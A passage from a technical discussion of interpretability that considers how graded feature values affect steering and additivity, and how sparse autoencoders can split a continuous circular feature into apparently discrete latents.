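Most of these consequences change if features have graded values. With the milder filter that Hänni and colleagues suggest, steering would need a minimum strength only when the target feature is absent. Additivity could then hold for changes to features already present but fail when new features are added. An experiment could test this by boosting the same latent on texts where it is active and on texts where it is not.

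Comparing single directions with mixtures can miss a feature with several dimensions if both directions in the mixture belong to it. If the feature occupies a plane and the model is equally sensitive to every direction in that plane, a mixture of two of those directions is another direction of the same feature. The exponent would then be 2, the same as for random directions.

SAEs can also make a continuous feature look discrete. If an SAE covers a circle with 24 latents, the active latent changes about every 15° as the feature moves around the circle. A researcher who looks only at which latent is active would see 24 separate states. Plateau experiments could expose this mistake by moving an activation along the circle and measuring how later layers respond. The response should change smoothly if the model uses the whole circle.
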